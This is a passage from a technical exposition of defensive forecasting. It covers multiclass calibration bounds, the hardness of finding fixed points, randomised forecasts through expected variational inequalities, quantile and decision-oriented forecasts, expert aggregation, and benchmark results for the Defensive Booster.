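By the theorem, if Skeptic's stake $S(f)$ varies continuously with $f$, some forecast in this set gives him no gain for any outcome. The proof uses the map that takes each forecast $f$ to the point of the set nearest to $f+S(f)$. This map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some $f$ unchanged. (In infinitely many dimensions, Vovk and colleagues use the Schauder–Tikhonov theorem instead.) At that $f$, $S(f)$ either is zero or points straight out of the set, so Skeptic's gain $\langle S(f),\,y-f\rangle$ is zero or negative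 for every outcome $y$. The binary rule's forecasts of 0 and 1 are examples of the second case.

To obtain K29, Vovk and colleagues first prove a law of large numbers for vectors in a Hilbert space. On each round, they multiply every component of the error $y_i-f_i$ by every feature of the forecast-object pair, which gives a table of numbers. Let $V_N$ be the sum of these tables, $D$ the greatest distance between two outcomes, and $c^2$ the largest value of the kernel. One strategy for Skeptic changes his capital over $N$ rounds by

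$$\|V_N\|^2-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|y_i-f_i\|^2\kappa_i ,$$

where $\kappa_i$ is again the kernel of round $i$'s pair with itself. If he starts with $D^2c^2N$, he can't go into debt in $N$ rounds. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, either he multiplies his capital by more than $1/\delta$, or $\|V_N\|/N$ is at most $Dc/\sqrt{N\delta}$.

Forecaster defends against this strategy by choosing $f$ so that

$$S_n(f)=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}K\bigl((f,x_n),(f_i,x_i)\bigr)(y_i-f_i)$$

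is zero or points straight out of the set. This is the earlier formula with vectors for errors. It guarantees the bound for $\delta=1$, and for every test function $g$ in the kernel's space,

$$\Bigl\|\sum_{i=1}^{N}g(f_i,x_i)(y_i-f_i)\Bigr\|\le D\,c\,\|g\|\sqrt N .$$

When the outcomes are kinds of weather, $D$ is $\sqrt2$ however many kinds there are. If the kernel is always 1, the total error vector after 10,000 days has length at most $100\sqrt2 \approx 141$, so the average probability given to each kind is within 1.5 percentage points of its frequency.

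Tests at particular levels of the forecast become harder to satisfy as outcomes are added, especially with sharp bins, because the forecasts can spread over more dimensions. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) studies multicalibration, which requires calibration on many groups of objects at once. With $n$ outcomes and $T$ rounds, the worst-case error summed over bins grows like $T^{n/(n+1)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 0.03 per round for three outcomes and 0.3 for eleven. The paper's algorithm has smaller error when the outcome probabilities have a simpler structure, and Forecaster needn't know the structure in advance. If the probabilities stay fixed, for example, the error grows only like $\sqrt{nT}$.

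*High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) shows that forecasters need roughly $d^{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ rounds to guarantee an error of $\epsilon$ with sharp bins and $d$ outcomes, even if they learn each day's true probabilities before forecasting. K29's $\sqrt N$ bound for a fixed smooth test avoids this growth, but Forecaster still has to find the point $f$.

### The cost of finding a fixed point

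Vovk and colleagues acknowledged that they had proved only that the forecast exists. They mentioned the Newton–Raphson method for finding zeros, but wanted a method guaranteed to finish within a stated time. With three outcomes, a program can search the triangle of possible forecasts, which has only 66 grid points if probabilities vary in steps of 0.1. With 50 outcomes, a grid with the same steps has about 63 billion points.

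A cleverer search is unlikely to solve the problem in general. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, studied deterministic forecasters who must pass continuous tests of calibration. They divided the simplex into small cells of width at most $\epsilon$, used a tent-shaped test function at each vertex, and added up the errors over all the vertices. They showed that if a forecaster could always bring the average error below a fixed power of $\epsilon$, in total time polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and the number of outcomes, then a randomised program could find approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games in polynomial time. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's mixed strategy is a best reply to the other's. Computer scientists widely believe that no such program exists.

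Their argument turns a forecaster into an equilibrium finder.

1. The forecaster predicts the joint moves of two players in a game.
2. Each player looks at what the forecast says about the other and draws a move from a best reply to it. Hazan and Kakade average the best replies over nearby forecasts so that they vary continuously.
3. Calibration makes the frequencies of moves, on rounds with similar forecasts, close to the forecast.
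4. Those frequencies come from best replies to the forecast, so a typical forecast is nearly a best reply to itself. This makes the replies an approximate equilibrium, and the program finds one by picking a round at random.

The argument requires the players to see the forecast before they move, so it doesn't apply to a forecaster who picks the forecast at random and hides the draw. But *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* points out that calibrated forecasters who randomise only between the corners of one small cell would also yield equilibria. Vovk's randomised theorem, which also mixes nearby forecasts, relies on a fixed point to find them.

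The result concerns the worst case with many outcomes and an error summed over all the vertices, so it doesn't show that K29's own equations are hard to solve. But K29 does have to solve a variational inequality, which means finding a point $p$ such that $\langle S(p),\,z-p\rangle\le0$ for every $z$ in a convex set. According to *Expected Variational Inequalities* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025), this is hard in general, even when $S$ is linear and a fixed error is acceptable. K29's $S$ comes from past errors, and this special form might make the problem easier, but neither result gives a fast method.

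### Randomising to avoid the fixed point

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, let Forecaster draw his forecast from a distribution that satisfies the inequality only on average:

$$\mathbb E_p\,\langle S(p),\,z-p\rangle\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } z .$$

This is an expected variational inequality. In the example with dry, rainy and snowy days, Forecaster could satisfy it by picking one of the three at random, with equal probabilities, and forecasting it with certainty. If it stays dry, Skeptic gains 0, $-1$ or 1 with equal chances, so the expected gain is 0, and the same holds for rain and snow. These random forecasts are all at the corners of the triangle, although the only safe deterministic forecast is at its centre.

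The example also shows the drawback of this freedom. With two outcomes, Forecaster needed to hide only the last digit of his forecast, but here Reality could make Skeptic gain 1 every day if she saw the draw. The condition allows the possible forecasts to be far apart, so someone who uses a single draw may receive a forecast very different from the average.

Zhang and colleagues solve the inequality with the ellipsoid method, which searches for an outcome vector $z$ that would give Skeptic a gain at every forecast.

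1. Enclose the possible forecasts in an ellipsoid and let $p_1$ be its centre. If the centre isn't a valid forecast, cut it off and try again.
2. Compute $S(p_1)$ and discard every $z$ that gives Skeptic no gain at $p_1$. This removes at least half of the ellipsoid.
3. Enclose what remains in a smaller ellipsoid and repeat with its centre, $p_2$, and so on.

The forecast $p=z$ rules out $z$, because Skeptic then gains nothing. Once the remaining region is small enough, some weighting of the points $p_1,p_2,\dots$ keeps his average gain below $\varepsilon$ for every $z$, and a standard convex optimisation finds the weights. The number of steps grows polynomially with the dimension and only logarithmically with $1/\varepsilon$. The method works even if $S$ is discontinuous, though there may then be no exact solution with $\varepsilon=0$.

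Farina and Perdomo use this in place of K29's fixed point. For a vector-valued test function $h$, their error bound after $T$ rounds is

$$\|h\|\sqrt{2D^2GT},$$

where $G$ is the largest value of the kernel (its largest operator norm, if the kernel is a matrix). The bound applies to the expected error over Forecaster's draws. A program should use a tolerance of $\varepsilon=D^2G/2$ on each round to obtain it, because the paper's derivation with $\varepsilon=D^2G$ drops a factor of 2. As with two outcomes, the $\sqrt T$ rate is the best possible. In the proof in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, Reality moves the chance of rain in response to the forecaster's accumulated error, which makes it costly to correct.

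The stated running time on round $t$ is a polynomial in the dimension $d$ multiplied by $\log t$. Farina and Perdomo's detailed analysis supports this for kernels that come from a moderate number of features. For other kernels, the time per round grows roughly in proportion to $t$, as it does for binary K29. Ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on $d$, reaching an average error of 0.01 takes on the order of $10^4$ operations in the first case and $10^8$ in the second. A simpler gradient-step method would need on the order of $10^{12}$ and $10^{24}$.

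### Rainfall in 50 states

Farina and Perdomo illustrate the method with daily rainfall in the 50 US states. They scale the units so that the vector of 50 amounts has length at most 1. Each morning, Forecaster announces the expected rainfall $v_i$ in each state and the expected product of the rainfalls in each pair of states, including each state with itself. He then constructs a joint distribution of rainfall with exactly these 1,325 expected values.

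The construction finds 50 perpendicular directions in which the forecast rainfall varies independently, in the sense of having no correlation. From the mean, it goes both ways along each direction until it reaches a vector of length 1, and it gives the two end points enough probability to produce the required variance. The rest of the probability stays at the mean. This makes two points per direction and one at the centre, or 101 in all. (A footnote in the paper gives the number as 51, but its own proof gives $2d+1$ points in $d$ dimensions.)

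With a linear kernel, the forecasts pass three kinds of test.

- **Means.** For each state, the errors in expected rainfall average out to nearly zero when weighted by any linear function of the object, such as air pressure.
- **Pairs of states.** The same holds for the errors in the expected products. If storms that hit Massachusetts usually hit Rhode Island too, the forecasts must reflect this. Farina and Perdomo describe this as a test of covariances, though strictly it checks the products from which covariances are calculated.
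- **Self-consistency.** The errors in expected rainfall also average out when weighted by any linear function of the 50 forecast means.

If the object has length at most $B$ and the weights have length $\|\theta\|$, the average error in each test is at most

$$4\|\theta\|\sqrt{\frac{B^2+2}{T}} .$$

With $B=\|\theta\|=1$, the bound is about 0.07 after 10,000 days. But if all states had equal rainfall, each amount could be at most 0.14 in these units, and each product at most 0.02. The bound doesn't fall below 0.02 until 120,000 days, more than 300 years. Actual errors may be much smaller, but on a record of realistic length the guarantee is too weak to be of much use for pairs of states.

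The tests also don't check the shape of the distribution. For a single state with a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.12, the construction gives probability 0.875 to rainfall of 0.2, probability 0.075 to 1, and probability 0.05 to $-1$. The mean and variance are right, but negative rainfall is impossible. Someone who needs realistic scenarios, such as for flood planning, would have to add tests or restrict the possible outcomes.

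For a single bounded number $y$, such as a student's test score, Farina and Perdomo forecast the averages of $y, y^2, y^3$ and so on up to a chosen power, which captures more of the distribution than the mean alone. They can require these forecasts to be right for every group of students that a shallow decision tree picks out from yes-or-no features. With $n$ features and trees of depth $r$, the error bound over $T$ rounds grows like $n^r\sqrt T$, so the depth must stay small.

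### Quantile forecasts

Another way to forecast a real number is to give a level that it will stay below with a chosen probability $q$. An engineer might want a river level that the water will exceed on only 10% of days, so $q=0.9$. Each ticket now costs $q$ and pays 1 if the outcome $y$ is at or below the forecast $p$. Perdomo and Recht apply defensive forecasting with the sum

$$S_t(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}K\bigl((p,x_t),(p_i,x_i)\bigr)\bigl(\mathbf 1\{y_i\le p_i\}-q\bigr),$$

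where the indicator $\mathbf 1\{y_i\le p_i\}$ is 1 if the outcome was at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise. A positive sum means that similar forecasts have been too high. If the sum is zero or positive at the lowest possible level, Forecaster announces that level. If it is zero or negative at the highest, he announces the highest. Otherwise, he mixes two nearby levels where the sum has opposite signs, so that the average stake is zero.

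With binary outcomes, mixing two neighbouring forecasts always kept Skeptic's average gain small, but here it can fail if the outcome falls between them. Suppose the stake is $-3$ at 2.00 metres and $+1$ at 2.01 metres, so Forecaster announces 2.00 with probability 1/4 and 2.01 with probability 3/4. If the river reaches 2.005 metres, the tickets pay at one forecast and not at the other, and Skeptic's average gain is 0.75. Moving the forecasts closer together doesn't help if Reality can always choose an outcome between them.

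Perdomo and Recht therefore assume that Reality draws each outcome from a distribution that puts probability at most $Lw$ on any interval of width $w$. She may choose a new distribution every day, after seeing Forecaster's probabilities but not his draw. If $L=5$ per metre, the river lands in the one-centimetre gap with probability at most 0.05, and Skeptic's average gain falls to at most 0.0375. Forecaster narrows the gap as the record grows, so these gains add up to a limited total. For every test function $g$ in the kernel's space,

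$$\Bigl|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\bigl[g(p_t,x_t)(\mathbf 1\{y_t\le p_t\}-q)\bigr]\Bigr|\le\|g\|\sqrt{L+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E[\kappa_t]} .$$

(The left side of the printed theorem has $p_t$ where it should have $q$.) Forecaster doesn't need to know $L$, and $L$ hardly affects the bound. Over 10,000 days, with a kernel of at most 1, $L=100$ raises the square root only from 100 to 100.5.

The assumption still fails for daily rainfall, which is zero on many days, so that no finite $L$ works. It fails in the same way for any measurement rounded to a few digits. But Forecaster needs the assumption only for tests that change abruptly with the forecast, such as one restricted to forecasts above 2 metres. If the kernel is continuous in $p$, then so is $S_t$, and he can announce a level where $S_t$ is zero. Skeptic's stake is then zero whatever the outcome, so the guarantee holds for every sequence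 without randomising.

The choice of test functions matters here too, since forecasts that ignore the data can pass a test that checks only overall frequency. To forecast a range, Forecaster can run the method twice, with $q=0.1$ and $q=0.9$. About 80% of outcomes should fall between the two forecasts, provided the $q=0.1$ forecast stays below the $q=0.9$ forecast. Separate runs don't guarantee this order, so a program should check it.

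## Using the forecasts for decisions and against rival predictors

Suppose a farmer decides each morning what fraction $a$ of his cut hay to cover. If it rains, he loses $4(1-a)^2$. If it stays dry, he loses $a^2$ in wasted work. When the true probability of rain is 0.2, he loses 0.4 on average if he covers half the hay, and 0.8 if he covers all or none of it.

A defensive forecast of a 0.2 chance of rain comes from the record of past errors, so a farmer has no reason to think it is the true probability. He can still act as if it were, provided the forecasts pass certain tests that depend on his losses.

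### Treating outcomes as coin flips

Let $f(x,p,y)$ be any quantity that depends on the object, the forecast and the outcome, such as the farmer's loss when he acts on the forecast. We want to compare its actual total with the total we would expect if each outcome were the flip of a biased coin, $\tilde y_t$, that equals 1 with probability $p_t$. Since $y$ is either 0 or 1,

$$f(x,p,y)=f(x,p,0)+y\,g(x,p),\qquad g(x,p)=f(x,p,1)-f(x,p,0).$$

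The expected value under the coin flip is the same expression with $p$ in place of $y$. Subtracting and adding up the rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t,p_t,y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\,f(x_t,p_t,\tilde y_t)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}g(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t).$$

The right side is the weighted error for the test function $g$. If $g$ belongs to the kernel's space, K29 keeps the absolute value of this error at or below $c\|g\|\sqrt T$, where $c^2$ is the kernel's largest value. The average of $f$ is then almost what coin flips with the forecast probabilities would have produced, even if Reality chose every outcome to make the forecasts fail.

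Perdomo and Recht call this property outcome indistinguishability, a term from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. Like every defensive guarantee, it covers only the quantities the forecaster prepared for.

### From forecasts to low regret

Let $\ell(a,y)$ be the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $\pi(p)$ be the action with the smallest expected loss if rain has probability $p$. For the farmer, $\pi(p)=4p/(1+3p)$. His regret is his total loss minus that of the best fixed action, chosen in hindsight. For any fixed action $a$,

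$$\begin{aligned}\sum_t\ell(\pi(p_t),y_t)&\le\sum_t\mathbb E\,\ell(\pi(p_t),\tilde y_t)+R_1\\&\le\sum_t\mathbb E\,\ell(a,\tilde y_t)+R_1\\&\le\sum_t\ell(a,y_t)+R_1+R_2 .\end{aligned}$$

1. The first inequality replaces the real outcomes with coin flips in the farmer's own loss, at a cost of $R_1$.
2. The second holds because $\pi(p_t)$ is the best action when the coin has bias $p_t$.
3. The last one returns to the real outcomes, this time in the loss from the fixed action, at a cost of $R_2$.

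To bound $R_1$ and $R_2$, let $B$ be the largest difference that the outcome makes to the loss from any one action. For the farmer, $B=4$, because leaving all the hay uncovered costs 4 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Perdomo and Recht run K29 with two features,

$$\Phi(p)=\bigl(\delta(p),\,B\bigr),\qquad \delta(p)=\ell(\pi(p),1)-\ell(\pi(p),0).$$

The squared length of $\Phi$ is at most $2B^2$. The chain of inequalities needs the test function $\delta(p)$ and the constant $\ell(a,1)-\ell(a,0)$, both of which have norm at most 1. So $R_1$ and $R_2$ are each at most $B\sqrt{2T}$, and the regret is at most

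$$2B\sqrt{2T}.$$

After 10,000 days, this bound limits the farmer's regret to 1,131, or 0.113 per day. We can tighten it by treating both errors together. Their sum is the weighted error for the difference of the two test functions. This difference has norm at most $\sqrt2$, so the regret is at most $2B\sqrt T$. K29* halves this bound to $B\sqrt T$, or 0.04 per day for the farmer.

These two features serve only this farmer, and the resulting forecasts may be of little use to anyone else. With the Fermi–Sobolev kernel, K29* gives him a bound of about 0.053 per day instead, but the same forecasts also give a guarantee to every other user whose $\delta(p)$ varies smoothly with the forecast, whatever their costs.

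### When the best action jumps

The argument requires $\delta(p)$ to be continuous in $p$, because otherwise K29 may have no root to find. The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong yes-or-no call and 0 for a correct one, violates this condition. The best call is "rain" when $p\ge0.5$ and "dry" otherwise. Rain raises the loss from a "dry" call by 1 and lowers the loss from a "rain" call by 1, so $\delta$ jumps from 1 to $-1$ at $p=0.5$. Perdomo and Recht mention the 0–1 loss as a case where the best action is easy to compute, but their regret bound doesn't cover it.

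No other deterministic method can achieve low regret for this loss either. *Prediction with Expert Advice and Game-Theoretic Supermartingales* (Chernov, 2010) gives an example with two rivals, one who always says "rain" and one who always says "dry". As on Dawid's sequence, Reality makes the learner wrong on every round. Exactly one rival is wrong on each round, so after $T$ rounds the better rival has made at most $T/2$ mistakes, while the learner has made $T$.

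The learner can avoid this by randomising. If he says "rain" with probability $a$, his expected loss is $|y-a|$. But Vovk points out in *Predictions as statements and decisions* that the best $a$ still jumps from 0 to 1 at $p=0.5$, where every value of $a$ is equally good. He compares the predictor to Buridan's ass, the donkey in the fable that cannot choose between equally attractive options.

Near 0.5, however, a poor choice of $a$ adds very little to the expected loss, so the learner can replace the jump with a ramp. If $a$ rises in a straight line from 0 at $p=0.46$ to 1 at $p=0.54$, his expected loss under the forecast exceeds the minimum by at most 0.01. A ramp half as wide halves this excess. The two-feature bound doesn't depend on the steepness of the ramp, though a steeper ramp requires more bisection steps. Vovk shrinks the permitted excess like $2^{-n}$ on round $n$, so it totals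 at most 1 over the whole game. He proves that suitable continuous approximations exist for any continuous loss that is convex in the action, provided the actions form a compact convex set.

Reality must choose the outcome before seeing the draw, as with random rounding. Vovk expects, but does not prove, that the learner will rarely need to randomise unless Reality is hostile, since the draw matters only when very different actions have nearly equal expected losses.

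Randomising doesn't help when the decision itself changes the outcome. Regret compares the farmer with a rival who faces the same weather, which is fair because covering hay doesn't affect the rain. The comparison fails in an example from Vovk, where the outcome always equals the decision. The predictor believes the outcome is always 0, so he chooses 0 and loses 1 on every round, and every outcome confirms his belief. He would have lost less by always choosing 1, but he never tries it, so even perfectly accurate forecasts don't lead him to the better decision.

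### Rivals that use the object

A fixed action is a weak rival if air pressure predicts rain. Suppose a rival instead computes a forecast $q_t$ from the object $x_t$, and we compare the two by squared loss. For any outcome,

$$(y-p)^2-(y-q)^2=2(q-p)(y-p)-(q-p)^2 .$$

The last term never increases the forecaster's regret, so it is at most $2\sum_t(q_t-p_t)(y_t-p_t)$. He therefore needs to control the errors $y_t-p_t$ weighted by the rival's forecasts and by his own.

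For linear rivals $q_t=w\cdot x_t$, Perdomo and Recht use the features $\Phi(p,x)=(1,p,x)$. If the objects have length at most $R$ and the weights $w$ have length at most $M$, they obtain a regret bound of

$$2\sqrt{T(5+4M^2)(2+R^2)} .$$

With $R=M=1$ and $T=10{,}000$, this is 1,039. Their proof bounds $R_1$ and $R_2$ separately. The identity above shows that the constant feature is unnecessary, and the features $(p,x)$ alone give

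$$2\sqrt{T(1+M^2)(1+R^2)} ,$$

which is 400 in the same case. K29* reduces it to 200, so the forecaster's Brier score is at most 0.02 worse than that of the best linear rival. He doesn't need to know $M$ in advance, because one run of the algorithm competes with all weights $w$ at once.

This guarantee is of little use if all the rivals are poor. If pressure has no linear relation to rain, even the best linear rule predicts badly, and the forecaster may do no better. Perdomo and Recht note that online gradient descent, which nudges the weights after each error, has a similar guarantee. In their view, the advantage of defensive forecasting is that the forecaster can also pursue calibration in the same run, as with their combined kernel.

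A kernel on the objects extends the method to curved rules. Vovk, in *On-line regression competitive with reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, considers real outcomes between $-Y$ and $Y$ and shows that a defensive forecaster's regret against any rule $D$ in the kernel's space is at most

$$2Y\sqrt{c^2+1}\,\bigl(\|D\|+Y\bigr)\sqrt T .$$

Vovk derives a similar bound from his Aggregating Algorithm, an older method for combining predictors. He also shows that Reality can force a regret of at least $2Yc\|D\|\sqrt T-c^2\|D\|^2$ for some kernel and some rule of the given norm. For 100 rounds with $Y=c=\|D\|=1$, the defensive bound is 56.6, the Aggregating Algorithm's is about 24.7, and the lower bound is 19. The older method has the better guarantee for this problem, but Vovk was interested in defensive forecasting because it seemed more versatile.

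With a suitable kernel, the average regret against every continuous rule tends to zero or below, as long as the objects stay within a bounded region. Vovk shows that continuity is necessary here too. Suppose Reality always picks an outcome with the opposite sign to the prediction, and moves the next object a little to the right after a positive prediction and a little to the left after a negative one. If each move is a third as long as the one before, the objects converge to a point. The objects followed by negative outcomes all lie to the left of that point and those followed by positive outcomes all lie to the right, so a rule with a single jump there would have predicted every outcome correctly.

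For other convex losses, Vovk used the same chain of three inequalities in 2006. He observed that it demands much less than full calibration and resolution. To evaluate his own decisions, the forecaster needs only one test function that involves the forecast, and he knows this function in advance. To evaluate the rivals, he needs many test functions, but they involve only the objects. He can therefore add the two kernels instead of multiplying them, which avoids the weaker bounds of a product kernel. The regret is at most

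$$\sqrt{c_\lambda^2+4c^2}\,\bigl(\|\lambda_D\|+1\bigr)\sqrt T+1 ,$$

where $c_\lambda$ is the range of the loss and $\|\lambda_D\|$ is the norm of the rival's loss as a function of the object and the outcome. This norm is infinite if the rival's loss lies outside the kernel's space, so in practice both the loss and the rival's rule must be smooth.

### Competing with experts

In prediction with expert advice, $N$ experts announce forecasts $f_1,\dots,f_N$ on each round, and the learner's goal is a total loss close to that of the best expert. The experts may be people, programs or scientific theories, and the learner doesn't need to know how they produce their forecasts.

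Defensive forecasting treats each expert as a gambler who bets that he will outperform the learner. Each starts with capital $1/N$. After every round, expert $j$'s capital grows or shrinks by the factor

$$e^{\eta[\ell(p,y)-\ell(f_j,y)]} ,$$

which exceeds 1 when his loss was smaller than the learner's. This is a legitimate bet if it isn't favourable at the learner's own forecast, meaning that

$$p\,e^{\eta[\ell(p,1)-\ell(f_j,1)]}+(1-p)\,e^{\eta[\ell(p,0)-\ell(f_j,0)]}\le1 .$$

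For log loss, which charges $-\ln p$ if it rains and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't, the left side equals exactly 1 when $\eta=1$. For squared loss, Perdomo and Recht use a lemma of Hoeffding's to show that the left side is at most

$$e^{(-\eta+\eta^2/2)(p-f_j)^2},$$

which is at most 1 for any $\eta$ between 0 and 2.

Let $G_1(p)$ be the factor by which the experts' total capital changes if it rains, and $G_0(p)$ the factor if it stays dry. Both depend on the forecast $p$, and $pG_1(p)+(1-p)G_0(p)\le1$. The learner looks for a forecast where $G_1=G_0$. Both factors are then at most 1, so the total capital cannot grow. If the factors are never equal, one of the forecasts 0 and 1 keeps both at most 1, as in the original theorem.

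The experts' total capital therefore never exceeds 1, and neither does any one expert's share of it. If $L$ is the learner's total loss and $L_j$ is expert $j$'s, then $\frac1N e^{\eta(L-L_j)}\le1$, and so

$$L-L_j\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta} .$$

The excess loss is at most $(\ln N)/2$ for squared loss and $\ln N$ for log loss, however long the game lasts. With 100 experts, these bounds are 2.3 and 4.6. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's Brier score is at most 0.00023 worse than the best expert's. Even with a million experts, the bounds rise only to 6.9 and 13.8. (Chernov gives $\ln N$ for the Brier loss because he adds the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the loss.)

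The absolute loss $|y-p|$ is convex but doesn't allow such a small bound. For losses between 0 and 1, Chernov multiplies each expert's factor by $e^{-\eta^2/2}$ to make the bet legitimate. The regret is then at most $(\ln N)/\eta+\eta T/2$, and the best choice of $\eta$ gives $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$. For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 303, compared with 2.3 for squared loss.

### The Aggregating Algorithm and second-guessing experts

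Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm gives each expert a weight $w_j$ proportional to $e^{-\eta L_j}$, so experts with large losses lose influence quickly. It then looks for a forecast $p$ such that

$$e^{-\eta\ell(p,y)}\ge\sum_j w_j e^{-\eta\ell(f_j,y)}\qquad\text{for both outcomes } y .$$

A loss is called $\eta$-mixable if such a forecast always exists. Multiplying both sides by $e^{\eta\ell(p,y)}$ turns the inequality into the condition that the experts' total capital does not grow. The two methods therefore enforce the same condition and have the same bound.

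In these two cases, the learner can even solve $G_1=G_0$ by hand. For log loss, the solution is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts, which is also what a Bayesian would announce after starting with equal belief in each expert. For squared loss, it is

$$p=\frac12+\frac14\ln\frac{\sum_j w_j e^{-2(1-f_j)^2}}{\sum_j w_j e^{-2f_j^2}} .$$

If two experts with equal weights give probabilities of rain of 0.2 and 0.9, the learner forecasts 0.53, slightly less than their average. If it rains, the weights change to 0.22 and 0.78. If both experts repeat their forecasts the next day, the learner forecasts 0.71.

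Defensive forecasting and the Aggregating Algorithm differ when an expert's advice depends on the learner's forecast. Vovk calls such experts "second-guessing". For example, an expert might always forecast five points higher than the learner. The Aggregating Algorithm computes its forecast from the experts' forecasts, which is circular when theirs depend on its own. A defensive forecaster treats $f_j$ as a function of $p$ when solving $G_1(p)=G_0(p)$. If the advice varies continuously with $p$, a safe forecast still exists and the bounds don't change, though the learner may have to find the forecast by bisection.

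Second-guessing experts can also enforce calibration. Suppose one expert always announces $p+\epsilon I(p)$, where $I$ is a triangular test function centred at 0.3. He outperforms the learner if forecasts near 0.3 have been too low by more than about $\epsilon/2$. Substituting his advice into the squared-loss identity and using the bound $(\ln N)/2$ gives

$$\text{bias near }0.3\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\ln N}{4\epsilon W} ,$$

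where $W$ is the weighted number of rounds with forecasts near 0.3. With 42 such experts, two for each of 21 test functions, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $W=1{,}000$, the bias is at most 0.059. The earlier betting strategy with 42 accounts gave 0.137 for the same numbers. The learner can include ordinary experts in the same pool, and each addition raises the bound only through $\ln N$.

### The Defensive Booster

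Expert advice works well only if at least one expert is good. Boosting is meant to build a good predictor from many weak ones, which may each be only slightly better than guessing. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) applies defensive forecasting to this problem.

The Defensive Booster has two guarantees that earlier online boosting methods offer only separately. Online gradient boosting has a Brier score close to that of the best weighted sum of weak rules on every sequence, but this is little help if every such sum predicts badly. Weak-to-strong boosting drives the number of wrong yes-or-no calls towards zero, but only if the weak rules satisfy a condition that may fail.

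A weak rule $h(x)$ takes values from $-1$, for a confident "dry", to 1, for a confident "rain". The forecast on the same scale is $m=2p-1$. Two auditors look for patterns in the forecaster's errors.

- **The weak-class auditor** checks whether any weak rule correlates with the errors. An online learning algorithm supplies its test, a value $h_t$ between $-1$ and 1, on each round.
- **The self-auditor** checks whether the forecasts correlate with their own errors. Its test is $\theta_t m$, where $\theta_t$ lies between $-1$ and 1.

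The forecaster mixes the two tests into a single stake,

$$S_t(m)=\lambda_t h_t+(1-\lambda_t)\theta_t m ,$$

and after each outcome adjusts $\lambda_t$ and $\theta_t$ by a simple gradient rule. The stake is a straight line in $m$, so he can find its root with one division. For example, if $\lambda_t=0.5$, $h_t=0.4$ and $\theta_t=-0.8$, the stake is $0.2-0.4m$, which is zero at $m=0.5$, and the forecast is $p=0.75$. If the line has no root between $-1$ and 1, he announces 0 or 1 according to the usual rule. This is far simpler than the search that *Defensive Generation* needs for outcomes with many dimensions.

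The guarantee for the Brier score follows from the squared-loss identity. The weak-class auditor controls the errors weighted by any sum of weak rules, and the self-auditor controls the errors weighted by the forecasts. The excess Brier score over the best sum shrinks like $\Lambda/\sqrt T$, where $\Lambda$ limits the total size of the weights in the sum. If some sum predicts perfectly, the excess shrinks like $1/T$.

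The other guarantee needs only the weak-class auditor. Each round has a weight $w_t=|y_t-p_t|$, the probability that someone who says "rain" with probability $p_t$ is wrong. The average of these weights is the randomised error. If no weak rule correlates with the forecaster's errors, no weak rule does noticeably better than guessing on the rounds weighted this way.

The weak-learning condition rules this out when the weights are large on average. It requires some weak rule to have an edge of at least $\gamma$ over guessing for every weighting with an average of at least $\rho$. The forecaster's randomised error must therefore fall to $\rho$ or to the order of $1/(\gamma^2T)$, whichever is larger. If the error stays high for long enough, the weights $w_t$ prove that the condition has failed and identify the rounds on which it failed.

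### How the Booster performed

Noarov and Roth compared the Defensive Booster with two single learners without boosting, four boosting methods with 100 weak learners each, and an aggregator that combines the four boosting methods' forecasts. They fixed the settings in advance and didn't tune them to each data set.

The Defensive Booster was tested on two synthetic streams of 3,000 rounds, designed to favour different rivals. The first has 100 useful binary rules, mixed with their opposites. On half of the rounds all of the useful rules are right, and on the rest exactly 58 are. A majority vote of the useful rules never errs, but any fixed weighted sum has a Brier score of at least 0.086. The Defensive Booster scored 0.0018, the best weak-to-strong ensemble 0.0033 and online gradient boosting 0.0338. The proved bound doesn't explain this success, because with an edge of 0.16 and the paper's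 constants it cannot guarantee an error below 0.83 after 3,000 rounds.

In the second stream, 35% of the outcomes are coin flips and the rest follow a noisy linear rule. Online gradient boosting did best, with a score of 0.1933. The Defensive Booster came close with 0.1965, while the best weak-to-strong ensemble scored 0.2467. On another synthetic stream, where one rule always points in the right direction and 199 are random, the Booster did worse than a single classifier without boosting, with a Brier score of 0.0119 compared with 0.0065.

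The four real streams concern whether bank clients take up an offer, whether electricity prices rise or fall, whether flights are late, and whether an office is occupied. The algorithms processed each stream in its recorded order. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Stream | Rounds | Defensive Booster | Gradient boosting | Best weak-to-strong ensemble | Aggregator | Best constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
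| Bank | 41,188 | 0.0800 | 0.0791 | 0.1026 | 0.0790 | 0.100 |
| Electricity | 45,312 | 0.0772 | 0.1516 | 0.1007 | 0.1006 | 0.244 |
| Airlines | 539,383 | 0.2094 | 0.2094 | 0.2354 | 0.2094 | 0.247 |
| Occupancy | 20,560 | 0.0071 | 0.0159 | 0.0103 | 0.0101 | 0.178 |

The Booster clearly won on Electricity and Occupancy, tied on Airlines and narrowly lost on Bank. It did less well on yes-or-no predictions. On Electricity, it was wrong 10.8% of the time, against 10.2% for an ensemble called AdaBoost.OL.

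The difference in speed is more consistent. Across the synthetic and real binary streams, the 100-learner ensembles took 20 to 66 times as long per round as the Booster, because the Booster maintains only one weak learner.

The method also works for bounded real outcomes. On three regression streams, its mean squared error was lower than that of online gradient boosting by 18% for household energy use, 29% for bicycle rentals and 17% for motorway traffic. For bicycle rentals, its typical error was about 73 per hour, compared with about 87 for gradient boosting.

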